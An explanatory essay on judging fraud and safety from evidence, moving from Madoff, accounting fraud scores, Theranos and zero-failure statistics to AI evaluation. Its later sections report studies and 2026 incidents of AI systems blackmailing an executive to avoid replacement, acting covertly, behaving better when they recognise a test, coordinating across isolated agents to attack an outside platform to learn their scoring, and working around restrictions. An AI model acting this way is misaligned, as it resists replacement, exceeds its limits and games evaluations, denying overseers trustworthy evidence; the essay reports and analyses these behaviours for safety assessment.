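A 50 percent probability of fraud is too low to convict anyone but more than enough to justify a check. Suppose an investigator asks an independent clearing house for records of the fund's trades. If such checks find no trades for 90 percent of fraudulent funds and, because of clerical mistakes, for 1 percent of honest ones, then finding none raises the probability of fraud to about 99 percent. Markopolos passed on a second-hand account of a similar check in an email to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in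 New York*. A fund manager reportedly asked Madoff for his trade tickets, compared them with the public record of option trades, found that none matched, and withdrew the money.

Warning signs can share a cause, so it would be wrong to multiply the odds again for each one. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *Madoff Whistleblower* counts 29 signs in Markopolos's 2005 report to the SEC and says that many are related. If a fund makes no trades, its returns won't follow the market, its options will be missing from the exchange's figures and its manager will avoid questions. Someone who has already seen two of these signs therefore learns less from the third.

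Evidence can also help decide between two kinds of fraud. Markopolos at first thought that Madoff might be *front-running*, or using knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. Madoff had the opportunity because he also ran a large brokerage, and front-running would have produced real profits. A Ponzi scheme would have explained his smooth record equally well. In 2002 Markopolos met 14 French and Swiss private banks and investment funds, which all boasted that Madoff still accepted their money although his fund was closed to new investors. Extra money lowers a front-runner's return and makes discovery more likely, but a Ponzi scheme can't survive without it, so Markopolos moved towards the Ponzi theory.

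### Why the warnings failed

Markopolos submitted versions of his analysis to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he called it highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, later investigated why these warnings had not led the SEC to uncover the fraud. His testimony is in *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure...* (2010), the record of a Senate Banking Committee hearing on the case. Kotz found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business. No one ever verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

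Staff came close several times:

- In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds which shares, but they got the records from Madoff instead of from the company.
- Examiners later drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which oversaw brokers, for data on Madoff's trades. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
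- A second team's assistant director asked a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. It replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and nobody followed this up.
- After the 2005 warning, enforcement staff learned from the NASD that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about. They took no further steps.

Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that the fear of too much data was mistaken, because a man who wasn't trading would have generated very little of it.

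The staff knew the pattern. At a hearing of the U.S. Congress (2009), the head of the SEC's examinations office, Lori Richards, agreed that steady returns of 10 or 12 percent over ten years would be a red flag. But many of the examiners were inexperienced, and their supervisors wanted to move on to the next firm. The examiners were looking for front-running, and Madoff encouraged them to look for it. He also spent hours a day with junior staff and told them he was on the shortlist to become the SEC's next chairman. Kotz thinks many people couldn't believe that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

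They trusted Markopolos less. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes an investigator who had "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst." In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (2005), an email exchange between examiners Peter Lamore and John Nee, Lamore wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money and was on a "fishing expedition." Nee admitted that what Madoff did was still a little mysterious, but thought a Ponzi scheme unlikely from what they had seen, which did not include any independent record of Madoff's trades.

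Lamore's point about money didn't fit the complaint. Kotz explained that the SEC could have paid Markopolos a reward if Madoff was front-running, but not if he was running a Ponzi scheme. Someone after the reward would have argued for front-running, which Markopolos called unlikely. Even if Markopolos did want the money, he could still have been right about whether the options existed.

Lawyers for Meaghan Cheung, the branch chief who received the 2005 report, pointed out that Madoff had deceived sophisticated investors and professionals for years. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung* is right that the fraud looks more obvious now than it did then. Kotz would reply that several private firms had refused to invest because of the same warning signs, even though they had no legal power to demand documents. But those firms are easy to find in hindsight, and we can't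 infer from them how many others examined Madoff and were satisfied.

The failed checks also did harm of their own. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured people. It should not have, because an examination that doesn't check whether the trades took place would end the same way for an honest fund and a Ponzi scheme.

### Accounting scores and false alarms

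Regulators can't investigate every company, so accounting researchers have built formulas that pick out suspicious ones from published figures. Daniel Beneish of Indiana University devised one of the first, the *M-Score*, in the 1990s. *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research* (Beneish, 2023), a set of slides, explains one of its eight measures, which compares the number of days a company takes to collect payment for its sales with the number a year earlier. Suppose a company sells $365 million of goods in a year, or $1 million a day, and customers owe it $30 million, which is 30 days' worth of sales. The next year it reports sales of $438 million, or $1.2 million a day, and customers owe it $60 million, which is 50 days' worth. The ratio of 50 to 30 is about 1.67, and anything well above 1 is a warning. The company may have invented some of the sales, or it may have given its customers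 longer to pay.

At one cut-off in Beneish's original 1999 study, his model identified 76 percent of companies that had manipulated their earnings and wrongly flagged 17.5 percent of the others. The usefulness of such a test depends on how common manipulation is. The table applies both rates to 10,000 companies.

| Share of companies that manipulate | Manipulators flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged company is a manipulator |
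|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15 | 1,747 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 76 | 1,733 | 4% |
| 10% | 760 | 1,575 | 33% |

In the middle row, a flag makes manipulation about four times as likely, but 24 out of 25 flagged companies are still honest. The test is no less accurate in this row, but honest companies are so common that the 17.5 percent of them it wrongly flags far outnumber the guilty ones.

Admirers of the score often mention that Cornell students used it in 1998 to flag Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal three years later. That one success doesn't show how many honest companies the same method would have flagged that year.

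Beneish and Patrick Vorst compared seven models in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud it identified. When they weighed the benefit of correct warnings against the cost of false ones, all seven models were too expensive for auditors, but several were worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations anyway. For investors, the M-Score was worthwhile, and so was one other model if they acted only on its strongest warnings. Newer models had nearly twice the M-Score's success rate, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, but they also produced many more false alarms. Because Beneish created the M-Score, the results would be more convincing if someone else repeated the calculation.

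Some of the false alarms may be undiscovered frauds. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to estimate how many such frauds exist in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024). Their method relies on the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's other clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check Andersen's work closely, and journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies. If Andersen's clients had been about as honest as other companies, any extra frauds that came to light among them would normally have stayed hidden.

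Dyck, Morse and Zingales conclude from this comparison that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large US public companies are committing fraud in any given year, with a range of 7 to 14 percent. The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients were less honest than other companies, but the researchers looked for signs of this and found none. If some frauds went undetected despite the extra scrutiny, the estimate would be too low.

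Some apparent false alarms may be undiscovered frauds. In the bottom row of the table, 1,000 of the 10,000 companies are manipulators, and the score flags 760 of them. If only a third of manipulators are ever discovered, a researcher will know about only 253 of those 760 and will count the other 507 as false alarms, along with the 1,575 honest companies the score flags. About a quarter of the apparent false alarms would then be correct. This calculation assumes that hidden frauds resemble known ones, but some may stay hidden because their accounts look normal.

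### Theranos and the signs that matter

People who compare a new company to a past fraud often pick the features that made the story memorable. Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its directors included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and Holmes gave polished interviews in a black turtleneck like the one Steve Jobs wore. In October 2015, John Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own device and most of the rest on ordinary commercial machines. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

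Theranos's refusal to let outsiders test its main claim was a stronger warning sign than its charismatic founder and famous directors, which plenty of honest companies also have. It had published almost no data that other scientists could review, as the medical researcher John Ioannidis complained in a journal article eight months before Carreyrou's report. When the pharmacy chain Walgreens was considering a partnership, its consultant asked to see the laboratory and to compare Theranos's results with a hospital's. Theranos resisted, and Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because it feared losing the deal to a competitor.

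Theranos said it was protecting trade secrets. That could explain why a company won't let anyone open its machine, but not why it would refuse to let a hospital test the same patients and compare the results, which would reveal nothing about how the machine works. An honest company with a good product would usually welcome such a comparison.

The two kinds of sign differ greatly in how much they raise the probability of fraud, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that 1 percent of start-ups are frauds, and that 60 percent of the frauds and 50 percent of the honest companies have a charismatic founder. Learning that a founder is charismatic raises the probability of fraud from 1 to 1.2 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of the frauds and 4 percent of the honest companies refuse a cheap outside comparison of their main product. Learning that a company refused raises the probability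 from 1 to about 17 percent.

In Bartha's terms, the refusal, unlike the directors' fame, is a critical factor, because the fraud could not have lasted without it. Still, investors might have done better to ask why so few of the directors knew anything about blood tests.

### False claims to use AI

Several companies have made claims about AI that fit these patterns. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed purchases for the app's users. According to the prosecutors, the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself, and workers in the Philippines made them by hand. They say he also restricted access to the internal figures that would have shown this.

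In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said that the system made human order-takers unnecessary, but the SEC found that most orders still needed a person's help. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado over its advertising claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. An independent test found that the tool was right 53 percent of the time on general text, little better than chance.

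Outsiders could show that Workado's claim was false by giving the tool some text and counting its mistakes. Nate's claim was harder to test because a customer who received the right shoes could not tell whether software or a person had ordered them. Madoff's payments likewise looked the same to customers whether or not he had earned the money by investing. In both cases, the evidence was in records that the founder controlled.

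These cases show that some companies lie about using AI, but not how many do. Regulators chose them because they expected to win, and they don't publish a list of the companies they looked into and found honest. None of the three companies developed the leading AI models, so the cases are weak evidence about the companies that do. All three also lied by claiming their software could do more than it could. Anyone who fears that AI companies are hiding a dangerous capability would need different precedents, such as manufacturers that concealed what they knew about the harm their products did.

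### What outsiders can check about AI developers

Someone who suspects a leading AI developer of fraud should identify which of its claims they suspect, because outsiders can check some much more easily than others.

| Claim | How outsiders can check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A released model can do a certain task | Give it new examples of the task | The developer may advertise only the successes |
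| An AI system has proved a theorem | Run the proof through a proof-checking program | The formal statement may differ from the famous problem |
| An unreleased model is much better | Only with the developer's permission | The developer may choose the tests |
| A private developer's revenue covers its costs | Only investors and auditors see the accounts | Customers may be spending the developer's own money |
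| The developer tests and monitors its models as it says | Only with access to internal records and staff | The developer may choose what the visitors see |

The first row gives little support to critics who call AI a con like Theranos. Theranos kept its device away from independent laboratories, whereas millions of people use public AI models every day, including people who would like to find them useless. A developer can still mislead these users, for instance by training a model on the questions of a well-known test so that its score overstates its general ability. But anyone can write new questions and see how the score changes.

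Machine-checked proofs require even less trust. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, a company with shares to sell or an AI system biased toward pleasing its developer. A human mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but this is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

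Developers' finances are closer to Madoff's case. A private company can announce its revenue without publishing accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from circular deals with suppliers. If the company sells shares to the public, US law requires it to publish audited accounts. Auditors can miss problems, but the accounts give outsiders the figures they need to calculate the M-Score.

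Safety practice is the hardest to check because the public sees only the developer's description of it. A developer may say that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, or that it monitors what its systems do inside the company. Outside evaluators can help, but an evaluator who reads only logs that the developer has selected is relying on the developer's honesty, much as the SEC relied on Madoff's in 1992 when it got his depository records from him instead of from the depository. It would be better if evaluators could choose which records to look at, question staff without a manager present and publish what they find. A narrow inspection may be worse than none if the developer then advertises it as a general verdict, as Madoff did with the SEC's inspections of his firm.

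Secrecy about finances or safety is only weak evidence of fraud, because honest developers also have reasons for it. They don't want competitors to learn their costs, and publishing the details of a security system can help people get around it. If 90 percent of dishonest developers and 80 percent of honest ones keep such records private, then learning that a developer does so should hardly change anyone's opinion of its honesty. Refusing a check is stronger evidence of fraud when the check is inexpensive and reveals no secrets, as it was at Theranos.

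Finding fraud would also not settle whether a technology is dangerous. A developer could invent half its revenue and still own a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers. Fraud can even cause the harm. Theranos had to void or correct tens of thousands of test results, including some that patients and doctors had relied on. An honest developer can also be dangerous if it misunderstands the system it has built. Investigators could have exposed Madoff by writing to the Depository Trust Company, whose records did not depend on him, but no outside institution keeps a comparable record of an AI system's goals.

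## What a clean track record shows when the feared event has not happened

No outside institution keeps a record of an AI system's goals, so people judge the system largely by how it has behaved so far. The security specialist Dan Geer gave the everyday version of this argument in a 2008 talk, which he quoted in the computing magazine ;login: (2015). Experts had long warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor", and Geer imagined a member of the public answering that anything so likely would have happened by now, and that each day without one makes it more likely that it never will.

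A day without the feared event is usually some evidence that a system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how many such days there have been and whether a dangerous system would have had them too.

### Estimates from zero failures

Suppose a machine has run 100 times without failing. Its observed failure rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that it can't fail. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession*, from the eighteenth century, starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n trials with s failures, the chance that the next trial fails is

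(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the failure rate as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of failures in n trials. With no failures in 100 trials, the estimate is 1/102, or about 0.98 percent. Another version starts from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and near 100 percent. Its formula is (s + 0.5) / (n + 1), which lowers the estimate to 0.5/101, or about 0.50 percent.

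The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a best estimate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 100 clean trials rule out failure rates above 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can't exclude a death rate of 2 percent, which would be alarming for a routine procedure.

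| Trials without failure | Laplace | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Rule of three (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.98% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The first two columns differ by a factor of two, which can matter for decisions. After 100 clean trials, Laplace's assumption implies a 50 percent chance of at least one failure in the next 100, and the Beta version implies 29 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that starting assumptions meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice in this way, and recommends using any real knowledge available. An engineer who knows that similar machines fail once in 10,000 runs has no reason to start, as Laplace does, by assuming that the failure rate is as likely to be above 50 percent as below it.

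Upper limits can also exaggerate risk when people combine them. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each has worked 100 times without failing. Assuming a 3 percent failure rate for every part gives a 26 percent chance that the machine fails. But if those were 100 runs of the whole machine, the upper limit for the machine is 3 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three for this compounding pessimism.

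All three formulas rest on the same assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** If a tester puts ten questions to a computer program ten times each, and the program always repeats its answers, there have been ten trials and not 100. The rule of three then gives a limit near 30 percent.
- **Conditions stay the same.** A surgeon's 100 clean operations on healthy young patients are weak evidence about frail old ones.
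- **Someone would have seen a failure.** A hospital that never contacts patients after they go home will miss the complications that start there.

### When the hazard is hidden

A dishonest fund manager pays investors on time because they are watching, unlike a faulty valve, which leaks whether or not anyone is watching. When people can hide a hazard this way, judging a clean track record also requires asking how often the hazard would show if it were present.

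Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system has a hidden hazard. If the hazard would not have appeared in any situation observed so far, the record would be clean whether or not the hazard exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 20 percent however many of these observations there are.

Now suppose the hazard would show itself in 5 percent of observations. The chance that a hazardous system gets through 20 of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, while a harmless system always does. The posterior is

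(0.20 × 0.36) / (0.20 × 0.36 + 0.80 × 1),

or about 8 percent.

| Chance that a hazard shows in one observation | Probability of a hazard after 1 clean observation | After 20 clean observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 19.9% | 18% |
| 5% | 19% | 8% |
| 50% | 11% | Below 0.001% |

One clean observation from the bottom row provides as much evidence as about 14 from the row above. It is therefore better to look for situations where a hazardous system could not easily appear harmless than to add more observations where it could. The harder situations include surprise inspections, checks against records outside the suspect's control, and occasions when the suspect would gain by misbehaving.

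People seldom know which row applies to them. If the probability of a concealed hazard starts at 20 percent, and half of such hazards would show in 5 percent of observations while the other half never would, 20 clean observations lower the probability to about 15 percent. More observations of the same kind can't lower it below 11 percent, because ruling out the hazards that never show requires a different kind of observation.

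### How much testing extreme safety takes

Even without concealment, a clean record is slow evidence for very low risks. Civil aviation rules allow critical systems less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that software meets such a target. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they calculated that after a time t₀ without failure the chance of lasting a further time t is

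t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of running for another 9,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, someone must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. Less testing is enough only if the observer was already confident in the software, and then most of the final confidence comes from that earlier belief rather than from the test.

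Repairing faults improves a program's reliability more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose testers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 5,000 such faults would still fail about once a year. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

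Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached the same conclusion for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in real use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month in real use and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the same testing takes 16 days. AI developers can also run thousands of copies of a model at high speed, but they have to invent realistic situations just as fast and judge what the model did in each.

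A developer's good history gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a method has produced five extremely reliable products out of five, Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 7 chance, about 14 percent, that the sixth won't be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so even this estimate assumes too much. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody's life depends on perfect software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, never allowed a claim that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants also relied on separate safety systems.

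In 2013, about 1.09 people died in crashes for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. (This is the rule of three again, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.) A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. A participant in an email discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day at the same speed, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

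Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. But RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate, 270 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so even one would leave the comparison inconclusive.

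Serious crashes are more frequent than fatal ones alone, so they can provide stronger evidence. According to Waymo's figures for its first 220.6 million miles, its cars had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance in the same areas. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. In an independent study of about 50 million of these miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally tell the police about. The institute could not calculate a rate for other companies because they report their crashes but not their miles.

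This is strong evidence about the roads Waymo uses. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini argued that RAND's calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. A forecast for icy mountain roads would need other evidence.

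### The Space Shuttle, the peso and the night guard

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the risk of such a loss at around 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

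The 24 successful flights did little to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79 percent if the engineers were right and nearly 100 percent if the managers were right. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3.

The engineers had better evidence than the number of successful flights. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and officials concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. *Feynman's Challenger appendix* (2010) reproduces a passage in which he compared the successful flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next."

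NASA redesigned the boosters and flew again, but it lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The programme ended in 2011 with two Shuttles lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39 percent at the engineers' estimated rate and roughly one in a million at the managers'. Even Laplace's rule would have been more accurate than the managers' estimate. After 24 clean flights, it gave a risk of 1 in 26 for the next one, which was less than three times the observed rate, while the managers' estimate was less than a thousandth of it.

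Economists call a similar trap the *peso problem*. From 1954 Mexico held its peso at 12.5 to the US dollar, yet in the early 1970s peso deposits paid noticeably more interest than dollar deposits. To anyone who looked only at the exchange rate, the extra interest seemed to carry no extra risk. In August 1976 the government gave up the fixed rate, and the peso soon lost more than a third of its value in dollars.

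Suppose a currency pays depositors an extra 4 percent in a normal year and has a 10 percent chance each year of a devaluation that costs them 36 percent. The average gain is zero (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 36). But there is a 35 percent chance that ten years pass without a devaluation, and an economist who studied only those years would find a steady profit and might call the market irrational. Savers who looked beyond the record could have noticed that the high interest rate was a sign that other people feared a devaluation.

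Forecasters can build misleading records in the same way. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a security guard at a shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. Whenever he hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, but the owner could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Alexander's other examples include a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing serious and a futurist who dismisses every new technology.

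The guard should be judged by the harm his mistakes cause rather than by how many he makes. If a robber causes one noise in 1,000, a guard who ignores them all makes one mistake. A more careful guard who checks every noise, catches the robber and raises ten false alarms makes ten mistakes, but he is still the better guard if a robbery does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Alexander also points out that people may consult several experts who all secretly use the same rule, and become more confident because the experts agree, even though they have added nothing to the base rate.

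The rule is still useful, because a guard who hears thousands of noises needs a quick way to dismiss most of them. If he calls the police every night, they will soon stop coming. The rule does harm when he treats his record as proof that a new noise is harmless too and doesn't check for a broken window.

### Dangers that leave no survivors

Nobody can look back on human extinction the way Mexican savers could look back on a devaluation. Philosophers call this limit on what survivors can observe an *observation selection effect*.

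Survival can still be evidence of safety. Imagine 100 inhabited planets, of which 50 are safe and 50 have a 90 percent chance of destroying their inhabitants. About 55 will still have inhabitants, and only about five of those will be dangerous. A survivor who knows this should lower their estimate of the chance that their own planet is dangerous from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

In the harder case, all 100 planets are alike, and nobody knows whether they are all safe or all dangerous. Some planets will almost certainly survive either way, and their inhabitants will all see the same clean record. There would be ten times as many survivors if the planets were safe. Some philosophers think this gives a survivor reason to believe the planets are safe, while others think that finding oneself alive favours neither possibility.

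People can avoid much of this dispute by counting smaller disasters, which leave witnesses. An AI accident that killed 10,000 people would be on record, so the absence of one is ordinary evidence about the risk of accidents that size. How much it shows about the risk of extinction depends on whether extinction would have the same causes as those accidents.

### AI systems that recognise a test

Developers put an AI model through thousands of tests before releasing it, and many of these tests give it a chance to deceive or disobey. The hidden-cause calculation applies to these tests if models can distinguish them from real use.

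Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes how models behave. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This comparison alone doesn't show that recognising the test changed its behaviour, since the runs may have differed in other ways.

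Schoen and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by withholding information or secretly breaking a rule, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers varied this awareness and found that it made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

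By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was limiting what testers could conclude. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but did not consider this much evidence either way because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts, also noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

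The table of hidden hazards shows how much this could matter. If a model would misbehave in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real, but recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 0.5 percent of tests. Twenty clean tests then lower the probability of a hazard from 20 to 18 percent, and lowering it to 8 percent takes about 200.

Behaving better in a test doesn't prove that a model has hidden goals, just as most drivers who slow down for a speed camera aren't planning a crime. A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks a scenario is fiction may play the villain and do things it would never do for a real user. Researchers can address both problems by making the test more like real use, for example by building it from real tasks. They can also dampen the signals inside a model that go with recognising a test.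 Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model behaved worse in some tests.

### What small failures reveal about large ones

AI has caused no catastrophe so far, but by the end of 2026 its record was not clean. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI had broken into an outside company's platform in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scoring them. In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, they had worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended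 live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Small failures are good evidence about large ones when both have the same causes. In Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about one crash that seriously injured or killed someone, so it means little that Waymo had none. But human drivers would also have had about 36 crashes with any injury, and Waymo's cars had five. If careful driving prevents both kinds of crash, the more common crashes show years earlier that the cars are safer. By the same reasoning, the eroded seals on the Shuttle were evidence of danger, because the process that burned a seal a third of the way through could also burn one through completely.

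A low rate of small failures can be a misleading sign of safety when large failures have different causes. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. An independent panel later found that BP had relied on its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. Wearing gloves and holding the handrail reduces injuries, but it doesn't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel, which is what led to the explosion.

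A chatbot that invents a reference is closer to a worker who slips on the stairs. The rate of such errors, even if it is falling, doesn't show how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. The 2026 incidents are closer to the seals, because in them AI systems pursued a goal past the limits people had set. Losing control would mean the same thing on a larger scale.

These incidents are weaker evidence for the theory that AI systems are hiding hostile goals until they can win. Such a system would have had good reason to avoid a conspicuous attack on an outside company, as a fraudster avoids petty theft. The incidents fit better with systems that put too much weight on finishing a task or scoring well, and too little on staying within limits. This flaw is less sinister, but it could still do great damage in a more capable system with more access. The incidents also support the expectation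 of Barnett and colleagues that people would get warnings before AI systems became strong enough to win, provided that developers act on the cause.

A developer might instead train away the visible behaviour and leave the cause in place. The next model's record would then look better but be weaker evidence of safety, because the developer would have removed the signs that something was wrong. One way to check whether the cause remains is to test the repaired model on kinds of restriction that were not used in its training.

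The incidents also violated two assumptions behind the zero-event formulas: that trials are independent and that events are recorded when they happen. Counting 1,200 isolated agents as 1,200 independent trials would have been badly wrong once they began to coordinate. In one of its cases, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report what its model had done, so a record compiled during those months would have left the incident out.

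### The case for long and varied use

Good behaviour in everyday use is some evidence of safety. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems every week, so even a very rare hazard should show up. If a hazard appeared in one conversation in ten million, and people recognised and reported only one appearance in a thousand, a billion conversations a day would still produce about 36 reports a year. A year with no reports would be overwhelming evidence against a hazard of that kind.

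Everyday use is also more varied than any laboratory test. People bring problems that no tester thought of, in every language and profession, and some deliberately try to make a model misbehave. More importantly, everyday use is real. If a system behaves well only when it suspects a test, being able to recognise tests doesn't help it here, because the files and payment details that users give it are usually genuine. To keep a clean record, a system willing to abuse such access would have to pass up millions of real chances to do so.

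Hiding is also harder for an AI system than for one fraudster. Madoff could maintain his story with a few trusted helpers. A concealed goal shared by every copy of a model would have to stay concealed in all of them, including copies that users had confused, provoked or pushed into very long tasks. If several developers' models had such goals, every one of those models would have to keep them hidden. Each additional way a hazard could have shown, but didn't, raises the likelihood ratio in favour of safety. Someone who thinks the record is worthless has to explain why the hazard would have stayed hidden in all these situations.

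The safety record of driverless cars is a fair precedent for this argument. Sceptics could reasonably dismiss the first million miles. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June, and the cars still had far fewer injuries there than human drivers. A record that holds up each time conditions change is better evidence than an equally long one from a single city, because it tests the assumption behind the formulas.

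A clean track record is most informative about harms that today's systems already have the opportunity to cause, such as stealing from users or giving them dangerous advice. It is much weaker evidence about a hazard that would appear only when a system could overpower the people in charge of it, since no system has had that chance. Systems also differ in how much opportunity they have had. An AI agent that manages a company's accounts for a year without misusing them has passed a harder test than a chatbot that could only talk. Developers will learn more if they widen a system's access in steps, and count the tasks and failures at each step, than if they grant full access at once.

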